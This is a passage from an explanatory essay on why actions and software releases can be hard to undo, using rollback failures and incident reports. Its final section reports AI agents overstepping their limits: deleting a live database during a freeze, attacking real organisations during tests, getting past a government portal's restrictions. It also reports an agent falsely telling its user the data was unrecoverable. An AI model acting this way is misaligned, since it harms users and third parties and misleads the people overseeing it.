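Before the shop can reverse the mistaken refunds, it has to find them. Suppose the faulty version handled 1,500 conversations between Monday and Thursday and issued 400 refunds, of which 40 were mistaken. Reversing all 400 would take money from 360 people who were owed it. Someone has to check each refund against its order record, but in this case the agent deleted the record. If 28 of the 40 customers repay when asked, and each case takes $6 of a clerk's time, the shop recovers $1,680 of its $2,400 and spends $240 doing so. That leaves a loss of $960, or 40% of the original error. These figures are invented, but a team can do the same calculation before release.

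The correction to the email resembles an example in the Enterprise Integration Patterns entry, where a company phones a customer to ask them to ignore a letter already in the mail. Such a correction works if it reaches the customer before they act. If the customer bought another lamp on Monday evening, she will still have two lamps after a truthful email arrives on Thursday.

The deletion is the only one of the three actions that the shop might reverse almost exactly. Loading Sunday night's backup over the whole database would restore her order but erase everyone else's orders since Sunday. Microsoft warns against this kind of restoration because it overwrites other people's changes. The engineers should copy back only her record, which may be awkward if they have changed the database's layout since the backup. Other programs may also have run while the record was missing. An accounting program,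 for example, may have reported a refund with no matching sale.

### Four classes of action

Gray's line between protected and real actions is too coarse for this case, because an emailed correction and a leaked secret would both be on the same side of it. Four classes are more useful:

- **Restorable.** The shop still has the earlier state and can put it back, and nobody has acted on the change in the meantime. An edit to an internal note is an example.
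- **Compensable.** A new action can offset the effect at a cost the shop can estimate, although the original action stays on the record. Most mistaken refunds belong here.
- **Reversible for a limited time.** The shop can restore or compensate until a deadline, and after that it may be able to do neither. A deleted record that sits in a recycle bin for 30 days is an example.
- **Irrevocable.** No later action can reverse or fully offset the effect, as when the agent discloses a secret.

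When an action can be undone only for a limited time, the shop has to find the mistake before that time runs out. If wrong deletions surface after 14 days on average, as in the earlier example, the shop can restore 88% of them from a 30-day recycle bin and all but about one in 600 from a 90-day bin. A short delay helps little with mistakes that surface this slowly. If the shop holds each email for ten minutes before sending it, only about one such mistake in 2,000 will surface in time. The ten minutes are useful only if a clerk or an automatic check looks at the email while it waits.

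### How the class of an action changes

Safin and Balta made reversibility depend on the action and the tool, but a single tool can produce effects in different classes. An agent's email tool can send a colleague a reminder, which needs no reversal. It can tell a customer the wrong delivery date, which another email can mostly correct. It can also send one customer's home address to another, which can't be undone. Labeling the whole tool "compensable" would mislabel the calls that matter most, so a team would have to classify each call by its content and recipient.

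How to undo an action also depends on what other people have done since. Suppose a customer has $100 in store credit, the agent adds $30 by mistake, and she spends $50, which leaves $80. If the shop restores the old balance, she has $100 again, as if she had never spent the $50. If it subtracts the $30, she has $50, which is right. Gray recommended this second approach for long-running work, where undoing one transaction must not erase a later one. It works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, and he noted that nobody knew how far it would generalize. It doesn't work for a delivery address, since there is no amount to subtract.

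If she spends all $130 before the shop notices, the subtraction leaves her balance at minus $30. The shop then has a debt to collect, or a loss if she never comes back. The agent's action was restorable on Monday, but her spending made it only compensable by Thursday.

Korth and colleagues want compensation to leave intact any work that relied on the original transaction's results, which they call dependent. In their example, a customer returns goods to a store. The sale had already led the store to reorder stock from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list, and whether to cancel either is a matter of store policy. They judge a compensated history by comparing it with what the dependent transactions would have done if the original had never happened. They can do this because they have the programs that generated the transactions and can reason about how they would have run. The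 shop has no such program for its customer, so it can guess that she would have waited a day for her lamp without the email, but it can't establish what else she would have done.

Even a successful saga leaves such traces. According to arc42's *Saga pattern*, a saga ends either completed or compensated, but never rolled back, because audit records remain, as does anything people have already seen.

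### Whether money or an apology can offset everything

One could argue that almost no actions are irrevocable, because businesses settle nearly every mistake with money or an apology. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), accepts that nobody can undo a real action but says that people can compensate for one. For firing a missile, the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

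Ordinary commerce strongly supports this reply. Hotels and airlines overbook because they expect cancellations, and they offer a replacement or a payment to people they can't accommodate. They also charge less for reservations that customers can't cancel, which in effect puts a price on reversibility. If the shop paid in full for every mistake its agent made, it could add those payments to its estimate of the damage per failure, and a small canary would still keep the total small. This works well for refunds and probably covers most of a customer-service agent's mistakes.

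But the reply leaves out the harm that remains after the records are corrected. In the missile example, the debit corrects the stock records but does not help the people the missile hit. Similarly, suppose the agent sends a customer's new address to a former partner she moved to get away from. The shop can pay for another move, but he will still have had the address in the meantime, and she may not consider any sum fair compensation for that.

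Compensation also depends on knowing whom to pay and how much. Microsoft notes that it relies on having enough information to undo each step. If the agent deletes a year of orders and there is no backup, the shop has also lost its record of whom it owes. The shop also needs enough money, and a $2 million loss from a canary meant to risk $5,000 might close the business before it had paid everyone.

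The shop could therefore count an action as compensable only if it can say, before the agent acts, who would receive the compensation, what it would consist of and roughly what it would cost. A $60 refund meets that standard, but disclosing an address or deleting records that have no backup doesn't. The shop may owe money after either of these, but it has to apply its safeguards before the action, for instance by having a clerk read any outgoing message that contains an address.

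## Why rollback fails in ordinary software: schema changes, stored data and load

Refunds and emails are hard to undo because their effects lie outside the shop's systems, but rollback can also fail for changes inside them. It restores the older version of a program but leaves whatever the newer version wrote to the database, and it doesn't reduce the number of customers waiting for an answer. Engineers were dealing with both problems long before anyone released an AI agent.

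### Renaming a column

A database's schema defines its tables, the columns in each table, and what those columns hold. Suppose the shop stores each order's delivery address in a column called `address`. Version 1 of the order service reads and writes that column. Version 2 uses a clearer name, `delivery_address`, and the team wants to release version 2 to 5% of customers first.

If the team renames the column on the day of the release, the service breaks immediately, because both versions use the same database and version 1 looks for a column that no longer exists. The canary receives 5% of the traffic, so the other 95% fails. Rolling back the program makes matters slightly worse, because every request then goes to version 1 and fails until somebody renames the column back.

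A more careful team keeps `address` and adds a `delivery_address` column. Version 2 writes only the new column, and reads the old one when the new one is empty. If each customer stays with one version, nobody sees an error and the canary passes. At 2,000 orders a day, a two-day canary at 5% writes 200 orders in the new form. The engineers then discover that version 2 miscalculates shipping charges, and they roll back.

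Version 1 finds no address for those 200 orders. This is the easier problem, because someone in the warehouse will notice a blank label. Other customers used version 2 to correct the address on an earlier order. For those orders, version 1 reads the outdated address from the old column, and the shop sends the parcel there without any error. If an engineer then deletes the new column to clean up, the shop loses the only copy of the new and corrected addresses.

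The number of stranded orders grows with the canary's share and with the time it runs. A canary that ran for the 42 days the shop needs to detect most slow-surfacing failures would leave 4,200 orders that version 1 can't read properly. The longer window would catch more failures but would make a rollback more damaging.

### Expand and contract

The usual remedy, called expand and contract, is to spread the rename over several releases so that both columns hold every address before the code switches to the new one.

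| Stage | What changes | Can the shop return to version 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand | The team adds an empty `delivery_address` column, which version 1 ignores | Yes |
| 2. Write both | New code writes each address to both columns and reads the old one | Yes |
| 3. Backfill | A separate job copies existing addresses into the new column | Yes |
| 4. Read new | Code reads the new column and still writes both | Yes |
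| 5. Stop writing old | Code writes only the new column | No, unless someone first copies the new addresses back |
| 6. Contract | The team deletes the old column | No, and the code from stages 2 and 4 no longer works either |

The team can no longer roll back to version 1 after stage 5 begins and the shop writes its first order to the new column alone. It can still go back one step, because the code from stage 4 reads the new column. In a plain rename, deleting the old column destroys no data, since by then the new column holds every value. But if version 2 merged separate street and city columns into one line of text, deleting the originals would lose the division between street and city, and only a backup could restore it reliably.

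Each stage also has to finish before the next one starts. If the backfill begins while one machine still runs version 1, that machine can add an order after the backfill has passed, and the order will have no address in the new column. The team would discover this at stage 4, when the code starts reading that column.

The drawback is that, with a two-day observation window for each stage, the rename takes twelve days, and for six of them engineers maintain code that writes every address twice. A small team under pressure may reasonably decide that a column name isn't worth it, but if it takes the shortcut, it can no longer rely on rollback.

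### Old code and new formats

The same problem arises whenever programs store data or send it to each other. In AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the Amazon engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri reports that the most common reason a rollback wasn't possible was a change of protocol, the agreed form in which programs write and exchange data. In his simplest example, a new version starts compressing the data it saves. The old version doesn't decompress what it reads, so once the new version has saved a single compressed file, the old one can't read everything in storage.

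Amazon avoids this problem by splitting the change into two releases. Suppose a service stores data in XML format and the team wants to switch to JSON. The first release, Prepare, lets every server read JSON as well as XML, but the servers keep writing XML. In the second, Activate, they start writing JSON. If the team rolls back Activate, the servers go back to writing XML and can still read the JSON files they wrote in the meantime.

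Each release can be rolled back on its own, but once JSON files exist, Amazon can't roll back both, because the version from before Prepare can't read those files. This is the same point of no return as stage 5 of the rename. Amazon therefore waits between the two releases, usually a few days, until it is confident that it won't need the older version. Servers must also be able to read XML until a backfill has rewritten every old file.

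Pokkunuri also recommends checking that every server has Prepare before ending the first release. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, but a single server that missed Prepare will fail as soon as it reads a JSON file. He checked every server when he coordinated such a change for Amazon's DynamoDB database. A canary of Prepare can't help much with this, because no JSON exists yet and a server with a broken JSON reader looks healthy.

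Some incompatibilities involve no stored data. In another of Pokkunuri's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if the signal is late. A new version sends it every ten seconds. During a gradual release, old servers start dropping their connections to new ones, so the canary damages the control group. The change is a single number, and Pokkunuri warns that such changes are hard to spot by reading the code.

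Amazon looks for these faults by rehearsing the rollback. In a test environment that resembles production, engineers release the new version to half the servers, then to all of them, and then roll back in the same steps, while simulated traffic uses every function. Pokkunuri describes two rehearsals that missed errors because the old and new versions never ran side by side, as they did when the errors occurred in production. In one rehearsal, each service had a single server, and in the other, the team updated all the servers at once to save time.

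### What 123 upgrade failures had in common

In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 failures in eight open-source systems that store or process data across many machines, including the Cassandra database and the Hadoop file system. They found the cases by searching the projects' bug reports for the word "upgrade", and at least two of the researchers investigated each case. They counted only failures that require an upgrade to occur, excluding bugs that also appear on a fresh installation of the new version.

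These failures were unusually severe. Developers gave 38% of them the highest priority, compared with 10% of other bugs. About 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general in an earlier study. In 34 cases the whole cluster went down, meaning every machine running the system.

In 63% of the cases, the old and new versions disagreed about the form or meaning of some data. Of these disagreements, 40% involved messages between machines, and a rollback should end those once every machine runs the same version again. The other 60% involved data on disk, which remains after a rollback. Another third of the cases came from a clash between the upgrade procedure and normal operation. In one of these, a program waited 30 seconds for a restarting machine, long enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade, and then marked the machine as permanently bad.

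In one Hadoop case, such damage stayed hidden while the new version ran normally. The new version had loaded a record of the file system saved by an older version, and skipped a part that the older format lacked. It later saved its own record without that part, and the next time it tried to load the record, all the files were inaccessible. Returning to the old version at that point would not have made them accessible again.

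Testing missed most of these failures. Of the 112 reports with enough information to tell, 70 came after the new version's release. Standard test tools run one version of a system at a time, so they can't produce failures that need two versions. The failures were not especially hard to trigger. None needed more than three machines, and nearly 90% happened every time under the right conditions. The projects' existing stress tests could have triggered half of the failures if run across an upgrade. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that did roughly this, and it found 20 unknown upgrade failures in four systems.

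That result suggests that a laboratory rehearsal is better than a canary for finding many of these faults, though it won't find all of them. Han, P C and colleagues (2026) report in *UpFuzz* that the earlier tool could trigger only a third of the failures in the original study. Their tool, which generates new tests, found 15 more data-format bugs, four of which lost or corrupted data, in the latest stable versions of three systems. They also analyse a known Cassandra bug in which a query for one row returned two after an upgrade. It occurred only if someone had deleted the table's last column and the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block, and a small canary could easily contain no such row.

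The study doesn't establish how often rollback fails. Zhang and colleagues note that users who escaped a failure by going back to the old version may never have reported it, so the sample probably underrepresents successful rollbacks. Upgrade failures are also a small share of all failures, only 7 of 198 in an earlier random sample. The eight systems studied are built to store data, so the problem should be worst in them. A service that only displays prices would have far fewer of these failures.

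### Knight Capital: rollback that made the loss bigger

On August 1, 2012, a faulty release cost the US brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million. The fullest official account is the settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had written new code for its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on a function, since discontinued, called Power Peg. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight.

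On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag still started Power Peg. In 2005, engineers had moved the code that counted completed shares and never retested Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when an order was complete. The router made four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

While Knight's staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. If the router divided orders evenly, the rollback raised the share of flagged orders that were mishandled from one in eight to all of them. The old program was safe only with the flag's old meaning, but incoming orders used the new one. After stopping the router, Knight still held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion worth that it had sold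 without owning. It could offset these trades only by trading again at market prices.

Knight installed the code on most of its servers days in advance, but the staged installation gave no warning because the exchange program that used the flag didn't open until August 1. Before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

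Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argues that the SEC order can't serve as a postmortem, an engineering report explaining how a failure happened. This is a fair objection, because the regulator was establishing that Knight had broken a rule on risk controls, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order supports the claim that removing the code increased the damage, but the SEC didn't estimate by how much or explain why the removal seemed sensible to the engineers at the time.

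### GitHub: two databases that had moved apart

At 22:52 UTC on October 21, 2018, maintenance on network equipment disconnected GitHub's main US East Coast data center from its network hub for 43 seconds. GitHub needed to return to an earlier state and couldn't, even though it wasn't releasing software. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), the program that manages its databases responded to the lost connection by directing new data to servers on the West Coast, as it was configured to do.

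When the connection came back, the East Coast servers held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, and the West Coast servers were taking new writes that the East Coast didn't have. Choosing either side would have discarded what users had saved on the other. By the time the engineers had worked out what had happened, the West Coast held more than 30 minutes of new data, and the engineers decided they could only go forward.

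GitHub had to restore the East Coast databases from backups, which were several terabytes and stored elsewhere, and then copy over everything the West Coast had accepted since. In the meantime, programs in the East had to send each write across the country, which made them too slow for many users. The engineers deliberately put the integrity of the data ahead of a quick recovery, and the service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. The gap that caused all this was small. One of the busiest groups of databases had only 954 unreplicated writes, but GitHub still had to examine them afterward and contact some users.

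### CrowdStrike: a fix that machines couldn't receive

CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The rollback was quick and correct, and machines that came online later were unaffected, but it did little for many machines that had already loaded the file. CrowdStrike's security program starts early when Windows boots, so an affected machine crashed, restarted and could crash again before it had been online long enough to receive the good version.

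CrowdStrike's rollback failed because it depended on the machines that the release had broken. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* reported that the company's published repair involved starting each machine in Windows' safe mode and deleting the faulty file. Assuming, for illustration, 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million this way would take over two million hours, though many probably recovered without it. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on July 22, and about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29.

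CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition that specified 21 input fields when the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Four earlier updates had used the same definition without trouble because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never needed to read it. One of the July 19 updates required a specific value there, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing field. The four earlier releases were therefore no evidence that this update was safe.

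CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it treated these frequent updates as configuration and sent them to everyone. It has since added canary testing and now releases these updates to successive groups of customers, with a waiting period between groups. That would have contained this particular fault because it was immediate and obvious. The number of machines affected is a poor measure of exposure on its own. GeekWire quotes Microsoft's estimate that the crash hit fewer than 1% of Windows machines, and Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to the critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run.

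On June 12, 2025, a Google Cloud outage affected 1.4 million users, according to Han and colleagues. They attribute it to the same kind of mismatch, in which two versions of a control service expected different formats for the same policy data.

### Rolling forward

GitHub rolled forward because going back would have destroyed data. A team should roll forward when returning to the old version would do more damage than the fault will do before a fix is ready. Suppose version 2 of the shop's order service has served everyone for a week and has written 14,000 orders in the new form. It overcharges 1% of customers for shipping by $5. At 2,000 orders a day, taking a day to write a fix would cost the shop about $100 in refunds, while a rollback would leave 14,000 orders without a usable address. If version 2 instead charged every customer's card twice, the shop would have to stop it within minutes.

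If the new shipping calculation is behind a feature flag, the team can switch it off without going back to version 1, and so keep the code that reads the new addresses. For the same reason, Amazon's first release lets servers read a format before any server writes it, so the team always has a version that can read everything on disk.

AWS advises a team that has rolled back in one environment to consider rolling back in others, even where customers haven't noticed a problem. If the fault seems specific to one environment, AWS suggests leaving the others alone and waiting for a release that contains the fix. Engineers therefore have to judge the cause of the fault early, when they know the least about it.

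The main risk of rolling forward is that the fix is a new release written in a hurry. On February 29, 2012, a leap-day bug brought down Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Zhang and colleagues recount that developers trying to fix it deployed an upgrade that was incompatible with a network component, which caused another three-hour outage. Brooker (2022) points out that staged release trades speed for safety, and during an outage every hour of waiting prolongs the original fault. A two-day canary for the shop's shipping fix would leave most customers with the faulty calculation for two more days, while skipping the canary would give everyone code that nobody has tried in production.

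A team can do some of this testing in advance. The talk *Upgrade failures in distributed systems* (2022) recommends repeatedly upgrading and rolling back a test system while injecting faults, and running the old and new versions together for as long as possible, because more time together makes exposing a bug more likely. Advance testing can't cover a fix that doesn't exist yet, so the shop should probably send an emergency fix to a small group first, even if only for half an hour, which is enough to catch a crash.

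### Overload that outlasts its cause

Rollback can fail even if the stored data are sound and every machine is reachable. Suppose the shop's product database can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers normally make 600. The old version of the price service tries each request once. To be more reliable, the new version tries up to three times if the database doesn't answer in time.

Nothing changes on a normal day, because the first attempt succeeds. Then a network fault slows the database for a minute, requests start timing out, and the new version repeats them. If *s* is the share of traffic on the new version, the database now receives up to

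$$600 \times \bigl((1-s) + 3s\bigr) = 600\,(1+2s)$$

requests a second. At 5% of traffic that is 660, which the database can handle, so it catches up when the network recovers. At 10% it is 720. With everyone on the new version it is 1,800, nearly twice what the database can do. Requests keep timing out because the database is overloaded, and the database stays overloaded because the service keeps repeating them. The network fault is long over, but the overload continues.

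The threshold is *s* = 1/3. A rollout that goes from 1% to 10% to everyone would pass both early stages, even if the network failed during them and the engineers watched the database recover. The calculation assumes that the database does the full work for every attempt, including those the price service has stopped waiting for. If the database could drop those, the threshold would be higher.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this pattern, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) collected cases from companies of very different sizes. In their terms, a system is stable when it recovers from a disturbance by itself, and vulnerable when it works normally but a disturbance can push it into a failure that sustains itself. Many companies operate in the vulnerable range all the time because running close to capacity saves money. *Vicious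 Cycles in Distributed Software Systems* (Qian, Fan et al., 2023) studied 33 similar failures, in which an event degrades a system and the degradation causes more such events. It notes that the resulting outages are often large and hard to recover from.

Whether rollback helps depends on whether the release introduced the retries. If it did, going back to single attempts cuts the load to 600 and the database recovers. If both versions retry, and the new version's only fault is a slow query that overloaded the database for a minute, rollback removes the slow query but the load stays at 1,800. The shop would then have to switch off retries or cut customers' requests below 333 a second, turning away almost half of them until the database catches up.

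The failure may also come long after the release. The shop could finish its rollout on Monday and run well for three weeks, until a network fault causes an outage. By then, nobody would connect the outage with the change to the retry setting. However long the shop had watched the release at 5%, it would not have caught the problem, because the problem doesn't occur at 5%.

Retries are only one way load can grow faster than exposure. In one of the Cassandra failures that Zhang and colleagues studied, each machine that upgraded caused all the others to update their copy of the schema. If each upgrade triggers one update on every other machine, a cluster of three performs six updates and a cluster of 1,000 performs 999,000. The actual failure produced millions of updates, which flooded the network. Someone looking for the unnecessary updates could find them in a three-machine test, but they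 add almost no load there.

GitHub had a milder version of this problem during its recovery. At a quiet time of day, engineers predicted when the delayed copies of its databases would catch up by assuming the early rate would continue. As users in Europe and the US started work and traffic approached its peak, the databases had more new data to process, and the delay began to grow again. GitHub solved this by adding servers to share the work of answering users.

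## Reported cases in which agents did lasting damage

Most of the failed rollbacks in ordinary software happened because engineers overlooked how two versions of a program would interact. An AI agent can do damage without a version conflict, by choosing to take a harmful action on a system its developers never meant it to touch. Replit, Anthropic and OpenAI have each confirmed cases of this since July 2025.

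### Replit: a deletion that the agent called permanent

Replit's AI agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it on an application with a live database. He had put the project under a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent deleted the database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

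Lemkin noticed quickly and posted about the deletion on July 18. The agent falsely told him that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin wrote the same day, in posts reprinted by LatestLY, that he had tried the rollback and it had worked. SFist (2025) reported that Replit later blamed the agent's answer on hallucination, meaning that the model had produced a plausible falsehood.

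The correct answer was in Replit's own quick-start guide, which, as The Stack pointed out, described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that included database changes. Like restoring a full backup, such a rollback also discards any good work done since the checkpoint.

The false answer could have made a temporary loss permanent. Companies usually delete old backups after a while, and a user who thinks none exist has no reason to try restoring one before then. Suppose the shop's agent deletes a month of orders and tells a clerk that they are gone for good. If the clerk starts re-entering the orders from emails, every new entry makes it harder to restore the originals without overwriting something. The shop should try to restore the records to find out whether they are recoverable, and it should be able to do so without the agent.

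Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had worked through the weekend to start separating development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on a draft can't reach live data. This fix reduces the agent's permissions. Giving the agent to fewer users wouldn't have protected Lemkin, because the damage required only one user with a live database.

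A few days after Lemkin's posts, the engineer Vanlightly came across another case, in which Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out. A folder on a personal computer has no checkpoints unless its owner sets them up, so recovering from such a loss depends on copies the owner made beforehand.

### Three outside organizations, reached from a test

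Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems by having them break into an invented company and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when some of these tests, run with an outside partner called Irregular, were connected to the real internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models also ran without the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic adds to its released versions.

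| Model | What it did | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented one | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour | 15 real systems that ran the package, then further systems at a security company whose credentials the package had collected |
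| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the invented one | One company's internet-facing application |

All three models saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognized this in its written reasoning in each of its four runs, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern consistent with newer models responding better, but concedes that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Each model also had a different scenario, which could explain the difference equally well.

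The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by July 24 and sent notifications on July 27, so the first victim went at least twelve weeks without a warning. When Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

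The registry's security systems removed the malicious package, which prevented new installations but didn't help the 15 systems that had already run it. The affected companies can replace the stolen credentials to make them useless, but they still have to work out what was accessed with them before then. They also can't take back the copied database rows. If the only copies outside the company are in Anthropic's records, the harm may be slight, but the company has to rely on Anthropic's word for that.

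The Mythos 5 run also broke the assumption that failures are independent. That single run affected 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. When the model published the package, it had no information that the security company existed.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine, with internet access and without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. According to the article, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health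 insurance. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got past the restrictions.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way to get back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effects relatively minor.

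The tabled documents make it possible to follow the delay step by step, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
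| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office knows | 92 |
| September 24 | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI took 83 of those 97 days, and it found the breach only because it was reviewing past agent runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had not detected the agent. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have been discovered without its email.

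Services Australia can delete the test file and close the vulnerability, and the responsible minister has asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, better-protected site. None of these steps can undo OpenAI's agent having read the files.

### Why a backup helped only with the deletion

Lemkin recovered his data because a second copy existed, so his database was restorable in the classification used earlier for refunds and emails. A backup would not have helped the organizations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents entered, because their data were never missing. The harm there was disclosure, which is irrevocable. After unauthorized access, the owner also has to investigate the system, since the intruder may have made changes that nobody has found yet.

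Deleted data can be restored only if a backup survives. If the account the shop's agent uses to delete orders can also delete the backups, one bad step could remove both, so the shop should store its backups under an account the agent can't use.

An irrevocable action can be less serious than a reversible one. By OpenAI's account, the Medicare agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Lemkin could have lost the records of more than a thousand companies. The shop would rather disclose a list of file names than lose its order history. But it can protect itself cheaply against deletion by making copies, and it has no comparable protection once its agent has sent out a customer's address.

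The intrusions also occurred at a stage that progressive delivery treats as safe. No customer traffic reached the models in Anthropic's tests or OpenAI's research agent, so the canary formula would have predicted no failures. The agents' connection to the internet exposed other people. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested a new version of its agent on invented customers but left the agent connected to the real email system.

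The people harmed weren't users of either company's agent, so they would have been in neither the canary nor the control group. An Australian government agency, for example, would not have sent a complaint or a satisfaction score. Engineers can catch this kind of failure by watching what the agent connects to. Anthropic says it could have done this by checking its test machines' internet access beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests.

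### What late notification adds

Prompt notification can't undo a disclosure, but it can prevent further harm. After the agent got into the Medicare portal, the same weakness was still there for others to find. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, and Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability 34 days later, on September 15. If the chance of another intruder finding the weakness were 1% per day, an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one more intruder in that time would be 29%. Over the three days Anthropic took from identifying its incidents to sending notifications, it would be 3%. Stolen credentials carry the same risk, since they work until the owner learns of the theft and replaces them. Delay can also destroy evidence. If the portal deleted its access logs after 60 days, the record of the agent's visit would have been gone before OpenAI sent its email.

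A short delay can be justified, because a company that reports every suspicious log entry will send many false alarms, and one that reports too early may give the victim a wrong account of what happened. But OpenAI's delay seems to have come less from caution than from having no procedure. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, and that this was "not good enough". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports that OpenAI now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and that an alarm goes off if a model in training uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is one incident, described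 by the company responsible for it, but the contrast with 83 days suggests that OpenAI could have avoided most of the earlier delay.

Australian politicians concluded that AI companies shouldn't be left to decide whether to report incidents. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the government said it would make reporting mandatory through legislation planned for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that notification was currently up to them, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported.

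### What case reports can't show

These cases don't show how often agents do lasting damage. To estimate a rate from Lemkin's loss, a researcher would need to know how many Replit users gave the agent access to a live database, and how many of those lost data without posting about it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, "do not establish an industry pattern".

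Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become public than others. Suppose that coding agents delete 100 databases, and the owners restore 90 from backups and permanently lose the other ten. If one in ten of the permanent losses becomes public but only one in 100 of the restored ones does, the public record would contain about one of each. A reader would conclude that half of all deletions are permanent, when the true share is a tenth. Lemkin's case became public even though he got his data back, perhaps because the agent had ignored a freeze and then given him false information, which is more newsworthy than a routine restore.

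Incidents may also go unreported because nobody notices them. The Anthropic and Medicare intrusions came to light only because the Hugging Face case led the two companies to search their own records. So the number of known cases rose in the summer of 2026 at least partly because companies had started looking, whether or not agents were behaving worse. Information Age reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide by the time of the October hearing. The Medicare breach has a detailed public timeline because an Australian senator asked for the documents.

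Nearly every account also comes from someone with a stake in the incident. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports of the Replit deletion, and its summary uses "reportedly" throughout. Much of the coverage retells Lemkin's own posts, so the five reports aren't all independent. Some of it quotes the agent's admission that it had run commands without authorization, but this is weak evidence about the cause because the agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data.

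Nolan (2026), in Fortune, wrote that Anthropic's models "broke out" of a testing environment that was meant to be isolated. Anthropic says the models used a connection that was already open, and calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' disposition to act as their developers intend. That description benefits Anthropic, because a test setup is easier to repair than a model, but Anthropic's account also includes details that count against it, such as the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and would give METR access to all the transcripts.

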